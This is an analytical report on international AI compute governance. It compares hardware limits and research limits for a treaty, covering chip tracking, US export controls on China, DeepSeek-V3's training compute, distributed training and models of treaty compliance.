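Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the circuits of the leading AI chips. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and three companies make nearly all of it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett points out that a small number of fabrication plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips. Inspectors could therefore count new chips by watching a few factories.

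Scher and Thiergart suggest recording each chip at a known point, such as the factory gate, and then keeping it under observation. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Newer chips could confirm their own location. A server would send the chip a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres from the server. An owner could fake the location by extracting the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, so this method probably needs more secure chips.

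The chip supply chain could become less concentrated. Barnett thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon make AI chips without huge plants, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. It is more likely that China will build more of its own plants. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports that China's largest chipmaker raised its capacity by about 10 per cent in the year to September, though that total includes older kinds of chips. An analyst quoted in the article says China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips.

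Chips that are already in use are harder to track. Barnett notes that smuggled chips leave no sales records, and that governments might stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. The United States has had trouble tracking chips even though American companies design most of them. Tao reports that in late November 2026 a White House adviser, Kevin Hassett, said Washington would tighten its export controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

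### Reversibility and harm to users

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. He rates losing track of chips as "difficult" to reverse and continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible". Governments can seize the hidden chips they find, and the rest eventually break or become obsolete, but a better training method remains available to everyone who has learned it.

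Models spread almost as easily as methods. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to prove to another state that all copies of a model are gone.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the difference between them may be smaller than it looks, because Barnett also writes that the spread of chips might be effectively irreversible if it goes far enough. He recommends that governments start tracking chips now, encourage small buyers to rent computing instead of owning chips, and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. None of his recommendations for the present would directly slow algorithmic progress, although he rates it as harder to reverse than the spread of chips.

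Hardware limits can harm ordinary users quickly, because the same chips train new models and run existing ones. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that in November 2026 DeepSeek imposed daily limits on free users of its chatbot and cut off long conversations to save computing power. A treaty like the one Barnett describes could do less harm by letting people keep using existing models, provided that inspectors could tell this use from training. If states didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off and lose all the benefits. A limit on research would not disrupt existing services and would mainly burden researchers.

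### Distributed training and inference scaling

Hardware limits usually exempt small clusters, and a developer could exploit this by spreading one training run across several of them. In ordinary training, many chips work on different examples and combine their corrections to the model's weights after every step, which requires very fast connections. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each cluster trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the clusters combine their changes, so slower connections between distant sites may be enough.

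If no time were lost to communication, 125 machines with eight H100s each could perform 10^24 FLOP in about four weeks. A real network would be slower, but inspectors would have to find many small sites instead of one large one. Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on distributed training.

He suggests that a treaty could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters so that large models wouldn't fit, or lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could also look for suspicious data transfers, although a competent violator might disguise them.

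The slower cables that could restrict a cluster to inference would also hinder distributed training, in which clusters exchange corrections to a model. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. Corrections for a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. A chatbot's answer takes up a few kilobytes, so the slow link could carry answers but not corrections. If clusters exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps, however, they would need 1/500 of the capacity, and the limit would have to be much stricter to hinder training. Restricting research on distributed training would therefore help keep a hardware limit effective.

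A training compute threshold doesn't count inference scaling, in which a model works on a problem for longer to get a better answer. A limit on chips still restrains it, because a model that uses 100 times as much compute on each problem needs 100 times as many chips to solve the same number of problems in the same time. Barnett thinks that if dangerous capabilities require a lot of inference compute, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. Each improvement in inference efficiency weakens this protection.

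### DeepSeek-V3 and American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of leading AI chips to China since 2022. These controls are the closest thing to a real test of a hardware limit, although they apply to only some countries, and developers elsewhere keep expanding.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known evidence that limits on hardware can fail. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. Sanderson and colleagues compare the reported 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours, about 11 times as many, that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama model performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse.

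The chip-hours DeepSeek reported are physically plausible. To perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, the chips had to run at roughly 30 per cent of their peak speed. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so training took about two months. A cluster of that many chips is close to the size at which governments might fail to find it.

But most of the 11-fold difference comes from one design choice, not from discoveries DeepSeek made because it was short of chips. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, about 11 times as many, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. Other researchers had published the mixture-of-experts design years earlier. Meta chose the simpler design because it makes training more stable.

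DeepSeek also benefited from releasing its model about five months after Meta's. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to ten each year, five months would account for a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. The two companies also used different data, and the reported hours cover only the final training, not the earlier experiments.

DeepSeek may also have benefited from other companies' compute. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reports that three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models. The agencies claimed that this let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million by pricing its reported chip-hours at $2 each. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. If they are true, DeepSeek-V3's low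 cost depended partly on the much larger training runs behind the American models.

Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

### Evidence from 2026

For most of 2026 Chinese developers appeared to be catching up despite the controls. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. A small gap in test scores can still represent a large gap in compute, because scores rise slowly as compute grows.

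Some analysts think a shortage of chips led Chinese companies to find better methods. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had made the calculations behind attention about ten times simpler because they couldn't just use more compute, as American companies initially did. In his 2025 paper on the compute needed for innovation, Barnett similarly suggested that strict caps could shift research towards methods that suit smaller training runs.

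But Chinese companies still had access to a lot of American hardware. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China the H200 and similar chips and began to review each case (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that NVIDIA chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3, a leading model from Moonshot AI. The narrowing gap is therefore weak evidence about what a strict hardware limit would do.

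A new rule restricted these rentals on 19 November. American chips now need a licence to go to a foreign data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to Cornelißen. BIS also required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that the chips would be diverted, but made an exception for many American companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms.

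At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take them about 11 years. Under the rule, Chinese companies can therefore rent enough compute to train a model like the best open ones of 2024, but not a frontier model of 2026 unless they combine many data centres or use chips in China.

The first reports suggest that tighter limits will slow development. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay it into 2027. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows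 as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) adds that Tencent has postponed its next model and that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028.

The rule was a week old when these reports appeared, and several of them rely on unnamed insiders. One insider blamed the GLM-5.5 delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation. Much of the slowdown attributed to the rule is still a forecast.

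A shortage of compute can slow developers while making them more efficient. In the week that the delay to its larger model became public, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is right, Z.AI made up for part of its compute shortage, but it still hadn't finished the larger model.

A treaty may slow progress more than the effects of export controls suggest. Under the controls, Chinese developers could copy published American methods and learn from American models, whereas a treaty that stopped all frontier training would leave nobody ahead to copy. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry faster. A treaty that covered both countries' chips would reduce that incentive.

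### Why the two limits reinforce each other

Hardware growth adds a second term to the formula for how long a threshold lasts. If a dangerous model needs R times as much compute as a violator can use, and each year the violator's hardware grows h-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows a-fold, the violator can train the model after

t = ln(R) / (ln a + ln h)

years. The table gives the result for R = 1,000. The growth rates are assumptions, not forecasts.

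| | Violator's hardware doubles each year (h = 2) | Violator's hardware stays constant (h = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency triples each year (a = 3) | 3.9 years | 6.3 years |
| Efficiency grows by 30 per cent a year (a = 1.3) | 7.2 years | 26 years |

The hardware limit alone adds 2.4 years to the wait, and the research limit alone adds 3.4 years. Together they add about 22 years, because the wait depends on the combined growth rate. If efficiency keeps tripling, the gap still closes quickly after hardware stops growing. Once efficiency is growing slowly, hardware accounts for most of the remaining growth, so stopping it causes a much longer delay.

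One-off measures also add more time when both limits are in force. If inspectors found and removed nine tenths of a violator's chips, R would rise tenfold. That would add 1.3 years if both kinds of growth continued at the higher rates, but almost nine years under both limits.

The 26-year figure holds only if the limit on hardware is nearly perfect. Small increases in hardware shorten the time most when everything else is under control. If the violator's hardware grew by 30 per cent a year, roughly the rate at which chip performance per dollar has improved, the time would fall to about 13 years.

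The calculation may understate the effect of a hardware limit because it treats a and h as independent, although a shortage of chips would also slow research. If stopping hardware growth cut the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to 1.73, half the original rate on a logarithmic scale, the top-right figure would rise from 6.3 to 12.6 years. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to say whether half is realistic.

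### The time to respond to a secret advance

A limit on research also becomes harder to maintain if hardware keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop improving AI capabilities for 36 months but continue safety research, and both keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumed its programme at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level.

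The follower could catch up faster if it started later in the pause, because it would have more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. A secret programme begun after 12 months would catch up in 8.6 months, and one begun after 24 months would take 5.7. The gap in capability between the two countries would be the same, but the leader would have less than half as long to respond.

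Gan then asks when each country would choose to comply. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average and the leader has w months to respond, the chance of catching a violation in time is 1 − e^(−mw). In his example, compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, undetected cheating is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. Compliance is at least as good as cheating if

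2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2 · e^(−mw)

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The chance of detection then needs to be only 32 per cent.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, however, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race. So m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056, and w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

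| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
| --- | --- |
| Original assumptions | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument, without data to support them. He gives the leader's secret programme a fixed window of 12 months, even though the leader's compute is growing too. If that window also shrinks, cooperation could end after 12.4 months. With the much higher catastrophe risks that his simulation produces, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

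He also assumes that the follower wins a decisive advantage by passing the leader's frozen level, though in his simulation the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because it resumes work after the pause. A 32 per cent chance of detection may deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

A freeze on chips would remove the cause of the shrinking window, since catch-up time falls only because research capacity keeps growing. Keeping algorithms secret would instead slow the spread of the leader's methods to the follower. In Gan's simulation, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the original 12, while halving the rate at which methods spread adds 2.9. The two halvings aren't equally difficult, and Gan doesn't model what either would require. In his simpler calculation,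 cutting either the follower's own research or the spread of methods by 10 per cent adds about 0.6 months.
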